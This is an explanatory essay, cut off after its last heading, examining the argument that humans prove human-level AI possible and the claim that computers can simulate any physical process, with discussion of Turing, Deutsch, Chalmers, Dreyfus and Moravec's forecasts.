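# Humans as an existence proof for human-level AI, and the claim that computers can simulate any physical process

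## The argument and the terms it uses

According to the existence-proof argument, human-level machine intelligence must be possible because human intelligence exists and is physical. "Human-level machine intelligence" here means a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks a person can do, about as well. This definition leaves open whether such a machine would be conscious.

People who build AI systems still use the argument. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, calls the human brain "the only existence proof" known so far that general intelligence is possible. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025 that the brain is a biological computer, and asked why a digital computer couldn't do the same things, according to The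 Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*.

The argument is appealing because about eight billion generally intelligent systems already exist, whereas nobody has ever seen anything like a starship travel faster than light. But Sutskever gives no reason in his sentence for moving from one kind of computer to another. The reason usually given is that a general-purpose digital computer (one that can run any program, given enough memory and time) can simulate any physical process. Writers tend to credit that idea to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, although he was more guarded in his 1951 lecture on the subject.

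### The four premises

With the missing step put in, the argument runs as follows.

- **Premise 1:** Human beings have general intelligence.
- **Premise 2:** Physical processes produce that intelligence.
- **Premise 3:** A general-purpose digital computer can simulate those processes accurately enough.
- **Premise 4:** A system running such a simulation would behave as intelligently as a human being.
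- **Conclusion:** Some program on some digital computer would reach human level.

Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, disputes Premise 1. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his view that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His example is chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search many lines of play. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but noted that people invented chess and built airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. The disagreement hardly matters here, because the argument's conclusion is about matching the human range of abilities, however wide or narrow that range is. A reader who sides with LeCun can drop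 the word "general" and still follow the argument.

Premise 2 concerns only intelligent behaviour and leaves open what consciousness is, so accepting it commits a person to less than it may seem. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying brains into software, call physicalism a convenient assumption but not a necessary one, because some non-physicalist theories would also allow a copied brain to have mental properties. They mention experiments in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. Someone who rejects premise 2 has to hold that a non-physical cause affects what people say and do, and that human intelligence depends on that cause.

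### What the existence of humans proves

In mathematics, an existence proof establishes that at least one object of some kind exists, sometimes without producing it. For example, among any 367 people at least two share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible dates, but this proof doesn't identify which people share one. A proof that supplies the object, or a recipe for it, is called a construction and is usually much harder to find.

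The existence-proof argument combines the two kinds of proof. Premises 1 and 2 use human beings, whom anyone can examine, as an example to prove that some physical system can be generally intelligent. The conclusion, however, is about programs, and the argument gives no example of one. Like the birthday proof, it concludes that a suitable program exists among all the possible ones without identifying it.

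The argument needs premise 3, a claim about what digital computers can do, to reach any conclusion about software. Every system that premises 1 and 2 cover is made of living cells, grew over many years and sits in a body. What these systems can do doesn't show what computers can do, just as diamond's ability to scratch steel doesn't show that butter can scratch it.

*The limits of the existence proof argument for general intelligence*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection in strong terms. It argues that a thing's existence does not show that it could have come about in any other way, let alone that software could simulate it perfectly. The objection succeeds against Sutskever's one-liner but has less force against the full version, because premise 3 states the missing claim and requires adequate accuracy rather than perfection. One commenter replied that people do not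 usually assume a simulation will fail until somebody proves otherwise. Another answered that people usually build simulations to understand or predict a thing, and seldom to replace it. Both remarks are fair, but they are not evidence about brains.

Premise 3 requires that computers can do what brains do, which is also easy to confuse with the converse. Hassabis describes the brain as a biological approximation to a Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer) and infers that a brain could in theory learn anything a computer can compute. Even if he is right, that would show only that brains can do what computers do. He is more tentative in the same interview about whether computers can match brains. "Maybe in the limit", he says, an ordinary computer could simulate or learn most natural systems, and he treats the limits of such modelling as something still to test.

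### Turing machines and what they can compute

Turing described his machine in 1936 as a model of a person calculating by rote. It has a paper tape, divided into squares and as long as the job requires, and a head that reads one square at a time. A finite table of rules specifies, for each combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol on the current square, what to print, which way to move and which state to enter next. A machine with four rules can print 0 and 1 alternately forever, with a blank square between them: print 0 and move right; move right; print 1 and move right; move right and go back to the first rule.

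According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a person calculates "by rote" when they have a finite list of exact instructions, can follow them with paper and pencil, reach the result in a finite number of steps, and never need insight or ingenuity. The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate in this way. It covers only this kind of calculation, not the behavior of physical systems such as brains, weather and stars.

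A rule table can be written as a string of symbols and put on a tape. Turing showed that a single machine, the universal Turing machine, can read any other machine's table from its tape and then imitate that machine step by step. A laptop is a finite version of this, which is why the same hardware can run a chess program and a payroll program. A universal machine with several tapes can carry out *N* steps of another machine in a time proportional to *N* log *N*, so its generality adds little computing time. If simulating a brain takes a lot of computation, that is because there is so much in a brain to keep track of.

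"Computable" has slightly different meanings for whole numbers and continuous quantities. A function on whole numbers is computable if some Turing machine can take any input and stop, after finitely many steps, with exactly the right answer. Addition and testing whether a number is prime are both computable. In standard physics, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane has infinitely many decimal places, so no machine could finish writing it out. A continuous quantity is therefore called computable if a machine can calculate it to any accuracy specified in advance. For example, π is computable because a program can produce as many of its digits as requested. For a process that unfolds over time, the machine receives the starting conditions to as many digits as it needs and returns the later state to within the chosen accuracy.

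Most real numbers have no program that generates them. All possible Turing-machine programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are vastly more real numbers than whole numbers. Turing gave specific examples of numbers that no program generates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Premise 3 could therefore be false, because the definition of a computer does not guarantee that physical processes are computable.

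The general claim behind premise 3 is the *simulation claim*: a general-purpose digital computer can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. Philosophers call it the bold physical Church–Turing thesis, to distinguish it from a modest version and a still bolder one. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in an article also titled *The Church-Turing Thesis*, explain why the claim must include the words "to any chosen accuracy". As the physicist David Deutsch pointed out, continuous systems cannot be simulated perfectly, because their states involve uncomputable real numbers.

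The argument also works with a weaker claim, the *brain-only claim*: a computer can simulate the processes on which human intelligence depends, as accurately as intelligence requires. Sandberg and Bostrom make nearly the same assumption, that brain activity is computable or that any uncomputable aspects of it have no functionally relevant effect on behaviour. If physicists found an uncomputable process at the edge of a black hole, that would refute the simulation claim but not the brain-only claim. A critic of premise 3 therefore has to show that a brain process on which intelligence depends cannot be simulated accurately enough.

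### Simulation and emulation

A *simulation*, in the sense of premise 3, is a computation that reproduces how a system behaves over time, by whatever internal steps. A *brain emulation* is a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference in symbols. Let a system have a state *x*(*t*) that changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and let a function *g* turn the state into an output *O*:

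*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, with state *X* and rule *F*, simulates the first if it starts from a closely matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. That simulation is also an emulation if *F* is the same rule as *f* when the states of one system are translated one-to-one into states of the other.

Copeland and Shagrir make a related distinction between simulating a process and duplicating it. They use the example of John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that all update at the same instant. A Turing machine changes one square of its tape at a time, so it cannot duplicate this process. It can simulate the process by working through the cells in turn and keeping the old grid until the new one is complete, which produces the same pattern.

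A model can match a sample of a brain's outputs without emulating the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

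Simulation is enough for the existence-proof argument, because no premise requires the machine to have a particular person's memories or to work internally as a brain does. But premise 4 is easiest to believe of an emulation. A system that follows the same internal rule as the original should keep behaving like it in untested situations, while a system that only fits past behaviour may go wrong there. This is probably why arguments about premise 3 so often turn into arguments about brain emulation, which is more ambitious than the conclusion requires.

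### What the conclusion leaves open

Suppose all four premises are true. Two questions remain: whether anyone can build the computer, and whether anyone can find the program.

Sandberg and Bostrom themselves warn that a process can be computable without being feasible to compute. Hassabis gives the example of predicting a protein's structure. An average protein has roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. A computer could in principle check them all, but at 10¹⁸ a second it would need 10²⁸² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Yet AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for this task, produces a plausible shape within seconds because it learned regularities from about 150,000 known structures. Even if one method is infeasible, another may work, and the same may be true of intelligence.

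The premises support only one kind of program, a simulation of the processes in a brain. Writing it would require measuring a brain in enough detail and knowing how its parts behave. Sandberg and Bostrom list knowledge of how the parts behave as an assumption separate from computability. They also assume that nobody needs to understand how the whole brain produces intelligence if the simulation gets the parts and their interactions right. Other programs may reach human level by different means, but the premises don't show what those programs look like or how long it would take to find one.

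The following sections are in the order in which someone evaluating the argument should check it. They start with the conclusion a speaker wants to draw and what Turing said, then examine premise 3, first for physical systems in general and then for the brain. The remaining sections cover the cost of the computer, the measurements a brain model would need, premise 4, and the search for a program.

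## Which conclusion the argument is being used to support

People cite human existence to support at least four conclusions: that machine intelligence is possible, that human abilities are the right standard for AI, that human-level AI needs a certain amount of hardware and will arrive by a certain date, and that AI designers should copy the brain. The four numbered premises support only the first conclusion, and each of the others needs additional premises.

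### As a reply to people who say it's impossible

Someone who says that no machine could ever be intelligent may mean machines of any kind or only digital computers. Premises 1 and 2 are nearly enough to answer the broader claim, because they imply that humans are intelligent physical systems. The only other premise needed is that people could one day build another system with the relevant properties. Answering the narrower claim, about digital computers, requires premise 3.

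Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught logician, provided early material for premise 3. Their 1943 paper, *A Logical Calculus of Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated a neuron as a device that either fires or stays silent at each time step. A cell that needs two incoming signals to fire computes "and", a cell that needs only one computes "or", and an inhibitory signal that stops a cell from firing supplies "not". McCulloch and Pitts stated that a net of such cells, with a tape and the means to read and write on it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. They added that a Turing machine can compute any number that an organism can.

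Later writers often credit McCulloch and Pitts with proving that neural nets can compute anything a digital computer can. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that they asserted such results without proving them, and that their nets are weaker than Turing machines, as they recognised. Their paper presents a theory of the nervous system, not a proposal for building intelligent machines. To draw an existence-proof argument from it, a reader has to assume that real neurons work like the simplified ones, and Piccinini doubts that anyone would now defend the simplifications in their original form.

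A version from the 1970s avoids that assumption. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as seeing no reason to think that machines have "any limitations not shared by man". Dreyfus then sets out the best argument he can find for this confidence. He gives it to an unnamed "committed formalist", so it may not be how Minsky himself would have argued:

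- The nervous system obeys the laws of physics and chemistry.
- Some physical device could therefore reproduce its behaviour, perhaps an analogue computer made of ion solutions.
- Anyone who knew the composition of the solutions could, in principle, write down the equations that govern them.
- A digital computer with enough memory and time could solve those equations.

Premise 3 now rests on physics rather than on a theory of neurons, as it does in a later essay by the physicist David Deutsch. Dreyfus accepts this reasoning but disputes what AI researchers inferred from it, which comes up below in the discussion of design.

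The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more explicit form in *The Singularity* (2010). He calls it the "emulation argument" and uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.

- (i) "The human brain is a machine." Chalmers means that it consists of law-governed parts interacting in a law-governed way, as every other organ seems to.
- (ii) "We will have the capacity to emulate this machine (before long)." His grounds are that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems.
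- (iii) "If we emulate this machine, there will be AI." An emulation would, by definition, replicate approximate patterns of human behaviour, and he takes that to be enough for intelligence.
- (iv) "Absent defeaters, there will be AI (before long)." This is his conclusion.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists "disasters, disinclination, and active prevention". He divides defeaters into motivational ones, where people don't want AI enough to build it, and situational ones, such as a nuclear war.

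A 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking, responding to a talk in which Chalmers gave the argument, objected to this clause. If a defeater can be anything that humans or nature put in the way, the post argued, the argument amounts to saying that something is true unless something else proves it false. The published definition mostly answers this objection, because it covers only obstacles to *using* a capacity. If nobody ever acquires the capacity to emulate a brain, premise (ii) is false. But Chalmers concedes in a footnote that the line between lacking a capacity and being prevented from using it is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side. He says this won't matter much for his purposes, but it matters a good deal to anyone who suspects that brain emulation is possible but too expensive, because they can't tell whether they have refuted the argument or only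 named a defeater.

Premise (ii) is also a stronger claim than premise 3. If computers can simulate physics arbitrarily closely, a brain emulation is possible in principle, but making one might take a thousand years. The timing depends entirely on Chalmers's second ground, the general progress of science. A critic can therefore accept all four numbered premises and still reject (ii).

Chalmers has a fallback for readers who think the brain does something no ordinary computer can. He points out that his conclusion doesn't require AI to be a computational system, so engineers might build devices that exploit the same unusual processes. This is a fair reply to someone who says machine intelligence is impossible, but it no longer supports the claim that a digital computer could achieve human-level intelligence.

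### As the standard AI has to meet

Demis Hassabis uses the existence proof to justify his definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence). In the Hassabis and Manyika interview, he defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has", because the brain is the only known example of general intelligence. He also supports this definition by comparing the brain to a Turing machine, which presents the brain as general enough to be the standard.

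This use doesn't need premise 3 or premise 4, because we can compare AI systems with people without believing that any system will match them. It does need a decision about whose abilities count. Hassabis, for example, would train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would also want it to invent a game as elegant as Go, and he would want a thorough search to find no gaps in its abilities.

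Hardly any human could pass those tests. Einstein found general relativity, and one or more people invented Go, but this doesn't prove that a single system could do both, along with everything else that great scientists and artists have done. Hassabis wants AI to match the best that the brain's architecture can do across the whole species, while the existence-proof argument concerns the range of tasks that a single person can do. An AI system could therefore reach human level in the argument's sense without being AGI in his, and this would not be evidence against the argument.

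"Existence proof" also has a nearly opposite use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* uses the phrase, in quotation marks, as a heading for machines that already seem intelligent, from thermostats and heat-seeking missiles to programs that prove theorems and diagnose infections. A machine that does a task shows directly that machines can do it, so this argument needs no premise about simulating humans.

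### As a basis for estimating hardware and dates

Some forecasters estimate how much computing the brain does and then work out when computers will do as much. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, lists the quantities this requires: the price of hardware, how fast that price is falling, how much hardware it takes to do what a brain does, and how much anyone would pay for it. The argument's numbered premises don't include any of these quantities.

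Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made forecasts of this kind for decades. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he recalls that in the 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and arrived at about 10¹² operations a second for the brain. AI researchers' computers then managed about 10⁶, a million times fewer. His paper *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) concluded that engineers could close the gap in ten years and that machines might be equivalent to humans "perhaps by the next decade".

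That didn't happen. Twenty years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) had raised the estimate to about 10¹⁴ instructions a second by scaling up from the retina. He predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s.

The larger estimate explains only part of the delay. By Moravec's account, the cost of transistors had been falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, a target a hundred times larger would take ten more years to reach, but his date moved by more than thirty. Some of the remaining difference arises because he based his early calculations on a million connected microprocessors and an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, while his 1998 forecast was about cheap machines.

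Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast has held up well. A gaming graphics card costing around $2,000 now performs roughly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, although these are more specialised than the general-purpose instructions he was counting. But to forecast intelligence and not just hardware, he also had to claim that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether he meant the typical researcher's computer. If so, Hanson wrote in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the field could speed up greatly by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

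Moravec thought that most intuition is unconscious and needs a lot of computing and stored knowledge, and that earlier AI researchers had tried to get by with "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". In 2010, Chalmers thought the main bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Both now look partly right, since the most capable AI systems depend on enormous amounts of computing and data, and also on learning methods that didn't exist when Moravec made his forecasts.

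Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would exist by 2030. According to Chalmers, he based this date on when people would be able to emulate a whole human brain, and Chalmers's impression was that most neuroscientists found such dates too optimistic. The deadline is about three years away, and nobody has emulated a human brain. If human-level AI does arrive by 2030, it will very probably come from machine learning, in which case Kurzweil will have been right about the date, but not for the reason he gave. In a 1996 article, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extrapolated hardware trends to predict a singularity (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) by 2021, which did not happen. He later marked the article "obsolete".

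### As a guide to design

The argument supports copying the brain as the safest way to build a generally intelligent system only if designers can tell which of the brain's features produce intelligence and which are accidents of biology, and only if copying the features that produce intelligence is easier than finding another method. Even if brains are the only generally intelligent systems we know of, we can't infer from them how many other designs would work.

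The philosophy blog iCog describes a period when many AI researchers were thinking along these lines, on the premise that the brain is "a super-efficient computer" and that AI will advance as people find out how it computes. The blog's main example is a chip that IBM introduced in 2011, whose components imitate how neurons fire. The chip recognised handwritten digits and played a video game. Other systems could already do both, but iCog praises the chip for doing them efficiently. This gives some reason to copy the brain to save power, but little reason to think AI has to copy it to become more capable.

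Other researchers wanted to describe thinking itself without modeling the brain. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), contrast the two schools. One simulated the interactions of neurons and took learning as its model of intelligence, while the other manipulated symbols by logic and took problem solving as its model. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which gave the field its name, mostly belongs with the second school. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues conjectured that any feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Their list of topics includes neuron nets, but the conjecture is about describing features of intelligence, such as the use of language, and doesn't mention the physics of brains.

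Either the Dartmouth conjecture or the simulation claim could be true without the other. A computer that tracked every ion in a brain might produce fluent conversation even if nobody could ever state precisely what using a language consists of. If linguists did manage to state it, a programmer could write the program without knowing anything about ions, even if some process in the brain turned out to be uncomputable. The Dartmouth proposal does include a claim similar to premise 3, that if a machine can do a job, then a programmed computer can simulate that machine. It then describes the major obstacle as an inability to write the programs, more than any lack of machine capacity.

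Dreyfus replies to the physics argument that AI researchers had confused the claim that a computer could simulate the chemistry of a brain with the claim that the brain thinks by applying formal rules. The second doesn't follow from the first. Planets obey differential equations without solving them as they orbit the sun, and an ion solution settles into equilibrium without going through the discrete steps a digital computer would take to calculate the result. Dreyfus adds that the computer wouldn't even be processing the same information as the brain. When someone looks at a textured surface, their brain processes information about how far away the surface is, whereas a computer simulating that brain processes information about concentrations and voltages.

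Almost nobody in AI was proposing to simulate chemistry. Minsky and his colleagues were writing programs that matched, classified and searched through symbols, and their approach depended on rules at that level being able to reproduce intelligent behaviour. Physics does not support this assumption. Dreyfus says that, by the same reasoning, aeroplanes and boats would count as Turing machines, since a computer can calculate their motion too.

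I think Dreyfus's reply succeeds against the researchers he had in mind, but it leaves the existence-proof argument standing.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that some artificial computation is thought from the claim that all thought is computation. Neither implies the other. Dreyfus attacks the inference from physics to the second claim, but the existence-proof argument depends only on something like the first, that some computation would produce intelligent behaviour.

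Chalmers overstates the disagreement when he lists Dreyfus among those who hold that no computational machine could ever emulate human cognition. In the 1972 book, Dreyfus grants that a digital computer could do so in principle but doubts that it could in practice. He bases this doubt on a calculation by Hans Bremermann, who argued that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. That limit does rule out some exhaustive searches, which was Bremermann's point. But Dreyfus doesn't estimate how much processing a brain simulation would need, so he doesn't show that the limit rules one out.

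### From "possible" to "near"

The most common mistake with the argument is to prove that human-level AI is possible and then write as if it were close. The blog iCog does this when it explains a hypothesis of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that a symbol-manipulating machine with the right software has everything intelligence requires. If the hypothesis is correct, the blog says, success is "just a matter of time" and depends only on the ingenuity of programmers. But programmers might need ten years or a thousand, and the hypothesis provides no way to estimate which.

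*Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, summarises Chalmers as arguing that because brain emulation "seems feasible", human-level AI "must also be feasible". This states the conclusion more confidently than the premise. "Feasible" can also mean either that a computer could run the emulation in principle or that somebody could afford to make one, so readers can miss the step from the first claim to the second.

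Early successes encourage the same mistake. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, complained in a talk quoted by Dreyfus that AI researchers who got a computer to do something for the first time tended to regard the remaining work as a technical exercise. He thought the step from nothing to poor performance was much smaller than the step from poor to good performance.

Bar-Hillel also made the opposite mistake of treating something far off as impossible. He claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for his toy box. Dreyfus noticed that Bar-Hillel's word "unattainable" could mean either beyond the computers of the day or impossible in theory, and that Bar-Hillel's argument supported only the first. Language models now routinely handle such sentences.

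A reader can catch the slide from possibility to prediction by finding the last place where the writer says "can", "possible" or "in principle" and the first where they say "will", "soon" or "inevitable", or give a date, then checking what comes between. If there is a date, the reader can test it by substituting another, because reasons that would support 2100 or 2500 equally well don't support 2030. Moravec's 1998 forecast passes this test as a forecast of hardware, because a price trend and a target together point to a particular decade. As a forecast of intelligence, it passes only if AI keeps pace with hardware, and the existence of humans is no evidence for that.

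## What Turing claimed, and what was later claimed in his name

Turing's 1936 claim was about people who calculate, his 1950 claim was about a certain class of machines, and his claim in a 1951 radio talk was about brains. Writers often credit him with premise 3, which is about physical systems in general, but two physicists published that claim in 1985, about thirty years after his death.

### 1936: what a clerk can calculate

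In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations by fixed rules, and many thousands of them worked for businesses, governments and research institutes. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a method of deciding whether any given formula in a standard system of logic has a proof, meaning a method that a person could carry out by rote. To show that no such method exists, Turing first had to define precisely what a person working by rote can do, so he modelled his machine on these human computers.

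Turing's main argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, starts from the clerk's limits. A clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, can see only a limited number of squares of paper at once, and changes them one at a time. What the clerk does next depends on the symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. Turing showed that one of his machines could do the work of any clerk with these limits. He couldn't prove that real clerks have these limits, and he described all arguments for the thesis as "fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

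Turing proved that the universal machine can imitate every other Turing machine. But a nerve cell isn't a Turing machine and doesn't work from a list of instructions, so neither this theorem nor the Church-Turing thesis applies to it without further argument.

### 1950: machines that move in jumps

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, went further and made a claim about *discrete-state machines*, which jump from one definite state to another with nothing in between. His example is a wheel with three positions that clicks round a third of a turn every second, unless somebody stops it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the positions. Two small tables describe this machine completely. One gives the next position for each current position and lever setting, and the other shows which position lights the lamp.

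A digital computer can store both tables, look up each step and report whether the lamp is lit. Turing claimed that a digital computer can mimic any discrete-state machine this way, given enough storage and speed and a new program for each machine. This is much easier to defend than the claim that computers can simulate any physical process. A clerk could follow a finite table too, so for machines with finitely many states the 1950 claim adds little to the 1936 one. But the tables can be enormous. Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 10^50,000 possible states, so an imitator would need a compact rule instead of a written-out table.

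Turing conceded that, strictly speaking, no discrete-state machines exist, because "everything really moves continuously". People treat a light switch as either on or off because the positions in between rarely matter. Turing separately answered the objection that in-between states might matter in a nervous system.

Turing's 1950 paper doesn't use human beings as an existence proof. He even excluded "men born in the usual manner" from the machines allowed in his test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He relied instead on universality, the ability of a digital computer to imitate any discrete-state machine. This let him reduce the question of whether any such machine could do well in the test to whether a single digital computer could, given enough storage, enough speed and the right program.

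### The 1951 lecture

A year later Turing did argue from the brain. His BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* contains nearly all of the existence-proof argument:

1. A digital computer can replace any rival design of calculating machine, meaning any machine that takes in data and later prints out results. It can't replace a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope.
2. To do this, the computer calculates what the other machine would do, and in particular what answers it would print, and then prints the same answers.
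3. So if some machine deserves to be called a brain, a digital computer that imitates it deserves the name too.
4. Real brains, including human ones, are a sort of machine.
5. Therefore a suitably programmed digital computer "will behave like a brain".

Turing's statement that brains are machines serves as premise 2, and his statements about imitation serve as premises 3 and 4. He didn't present the result as proved. He introduced the statement about real brains with "if it is accepted that", then said the argument rests on several assumptions that people "can quite reasonably" challenge.

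One assumption is that the brain is more like a calculator than a bulldozer. A computer can work out where a bulldozer would push a heap of earth without moving any earth, whereas a calculator's whole job is to work out the answer. Turing didn't think this assumption would cause much trouble, since he was talking about mechanical brains and not mechanical "feet or jaws".

He also assumed that the brain's behaviour is "in principle predictable by calculation", which is close to the brain-only claim. Turing said that nobody knew how to do such a calculation, and that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had used quantum mechanics to argue that it was impossible even in theory. Turing would have had reason to cite his 1936 work here if he had thought it settled the matter, but he instead listed the assumption among the things a listener might doubt.

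The remaining assumption was that the computer would have enough storage and speed. Turing thought the machines of 1951 probably had enough speed but too little storage. He said that imitating a brain would require a larger computer but not a more complicated one, because all the extra complexity would go into the program.

Nobody knew how to write that program. Turing compared the problem to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island. The writer wouldn't have enough paper, and wouldn't know what to write even with enough. He thought this was the wisest reason to object to the phrase "mechanical brain", and said he fully agreed with that objection.

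He did expect somebody to find the program eventually. He thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to tell it from a human being. But he presented this as his own opinion, with "plenty of room for others", and he didn't treat "possible" as if it meant "soon" anywhere in the lecture. He said only that machines that think better than people do, if they came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

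### 1985: from clerks to physics

The physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch independently published versions of the simulation claim in 1985. Wolfram wrote that universal computers "can simulate any physical system" and called this a physical form of the Church–Turing hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records.

Turing had claimed that his machine could compute everything that people "would naturally" regard as computable. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) explicitly proposed to reinterpret this as everything that a real physical system could compute. He argued that it would be hard to regard a function as naturally computable if nothing in nature could compute it, and equally hard to deny that a function was naturally computable if something in nature could. This changes "naturally" from a description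 of how people would regard a function to a reference to nature.

Deutsch's resulting principle is that a universal computer of some kind, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every physical system that finite resources could produce. He considered this "both better defined and more physical" than Turing's wording. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Church-Turing thesis, agrees that it is more physical but objects that it is a completely different claim, so it can't be a better definition of what Turing meant.

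Deutsch regarded his principle as a claim about physics, not mathematics. He pointed out that pocket calculators work only because the laws of physics happen to permit objects that add and multiply, and that there is no prior reason for physical laws to stay within the limits of algorithms. He compared the principle to the conservation of energy. No single experiment could directly refute either one, but physicists would have to give up either if a theory that contradicted it kept passing its tests.

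The paper's theorem is about a *universal quantum computer*, a machine that can operate on combinations of 0 and 1 as well as on definite 0s and 1s. Deutsch argued that it could perfectly simulate any physical system with a finite-dimensional state space. In such a system, every state is a combination of a fixed, finite number of basic states. For example, ten particles with two basic states each form a system with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 basic states. But Arrighi and Dowek (2011) point out in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* that even a single particle that can move along a line has an infinite-dimensional state space in quantum theory.

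Whether the theorem applies to the real world therefore depends on whether real systems are finite-dimensional. Deutsch gave a reason to think they are. If physicists are right about black hole thermodynamics, anything inside a surface of limited area has only finitely many distinguishable states. But he wrote that the question of whether nature obeys his principle "must remain open" until physicists better understand the universe's possible states and how they change.

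The theorem is also about quantum computers, whereas premise 3 is about ordinary digital ones, but this gap is easier to close. Deutsch showed that a Turing machine can compute every function on whole numbers that his quantum computer can. Arrighi and Dowek add that a person could simulate a quantum computer with pencil and paper by multiplying matrices, although very inefficiently. An ordinary computer can therefore simulate a quantum computer to any chosen accuracy if it has enough time and memory.

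Deutsch also did not prove that quantum theory rules out uncomputable processes. The physicist Michael Nielsen showed that the theory's postulates, taken literally, allow a process that would reveal whether any given computer program eventually stops or runs forever, which no Turing machine can do for every program. Arrighi and Dowek explain that Nielsen's argument and Deutsch's are both valid. Deutsch was reasoning about what quantum computers can do, and Nielsen about everything the postulates permit. Nobody has found Nielsen's process in nature, but a proof that covered all of quantum theory would have to exclude it.

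### "Creative Blocks"

Deutsch returned to the subject in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. In an abridged version from the Oxford Martin School (2012), he writes that the attempt to build AGI had made "no progress whatever" in sixty years but that AGI "must be possible". His reason is the universality of computation, which he calls a deep property of the laws of physics. He argues that some program on a general-purpose computer could emulate, in arbitrarily fine detail, everything that those laws require physical objects, including brains, to do.

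In the full essay, Deutsch adds that he proved this universality in the 1980s. The Conscious Entities blog post *Why no AGI?* (2015) objects that he seems to have proved the universality of quantum computation, which is a broader notion than Turing's. The post describes the theorem fairly, but the difference matters little here because the essay allows the computer as much time and memory as it needs.

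A more serious problem is that the theorem doesn't establish that nature obeys the principle, as Deutsch acknowledged in 1985. The essay's claim is weaker than the paper's, since simulation in "arbitrarily fine detail" is easier to achieve than perfect simulation. Deutsch could also point out that physicists have not observed any process that violates the principle. That would be good evidence, of the same kind that supports the conservation of energy, but not proof.

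Deutsch could have relied on the weaker claim that computers can simulate brains. The obvious objection is that brains might depend on physics beyond present quantum theory. He mentions this suggestion in his essay and rejects it, but leaves out his reasons as beyond the essay's scope.

Deutsch's account of who had the idea first has changed over the years. In 1985 he argued that a physical principle was implicit in Church's and Turing's hypothesis. According to Conscious Entities, in the 2012 essay he credited Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical general-purpose computer in the nineteenth century, with conjecturing this principle. In a prize lecture, *The Mathematicians’ Misconception* (2018), he said he suspected that Babbage's colleague Ada Lovelace had understood universality before Babbage did.

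### Whether Turing's thesis was also about machines

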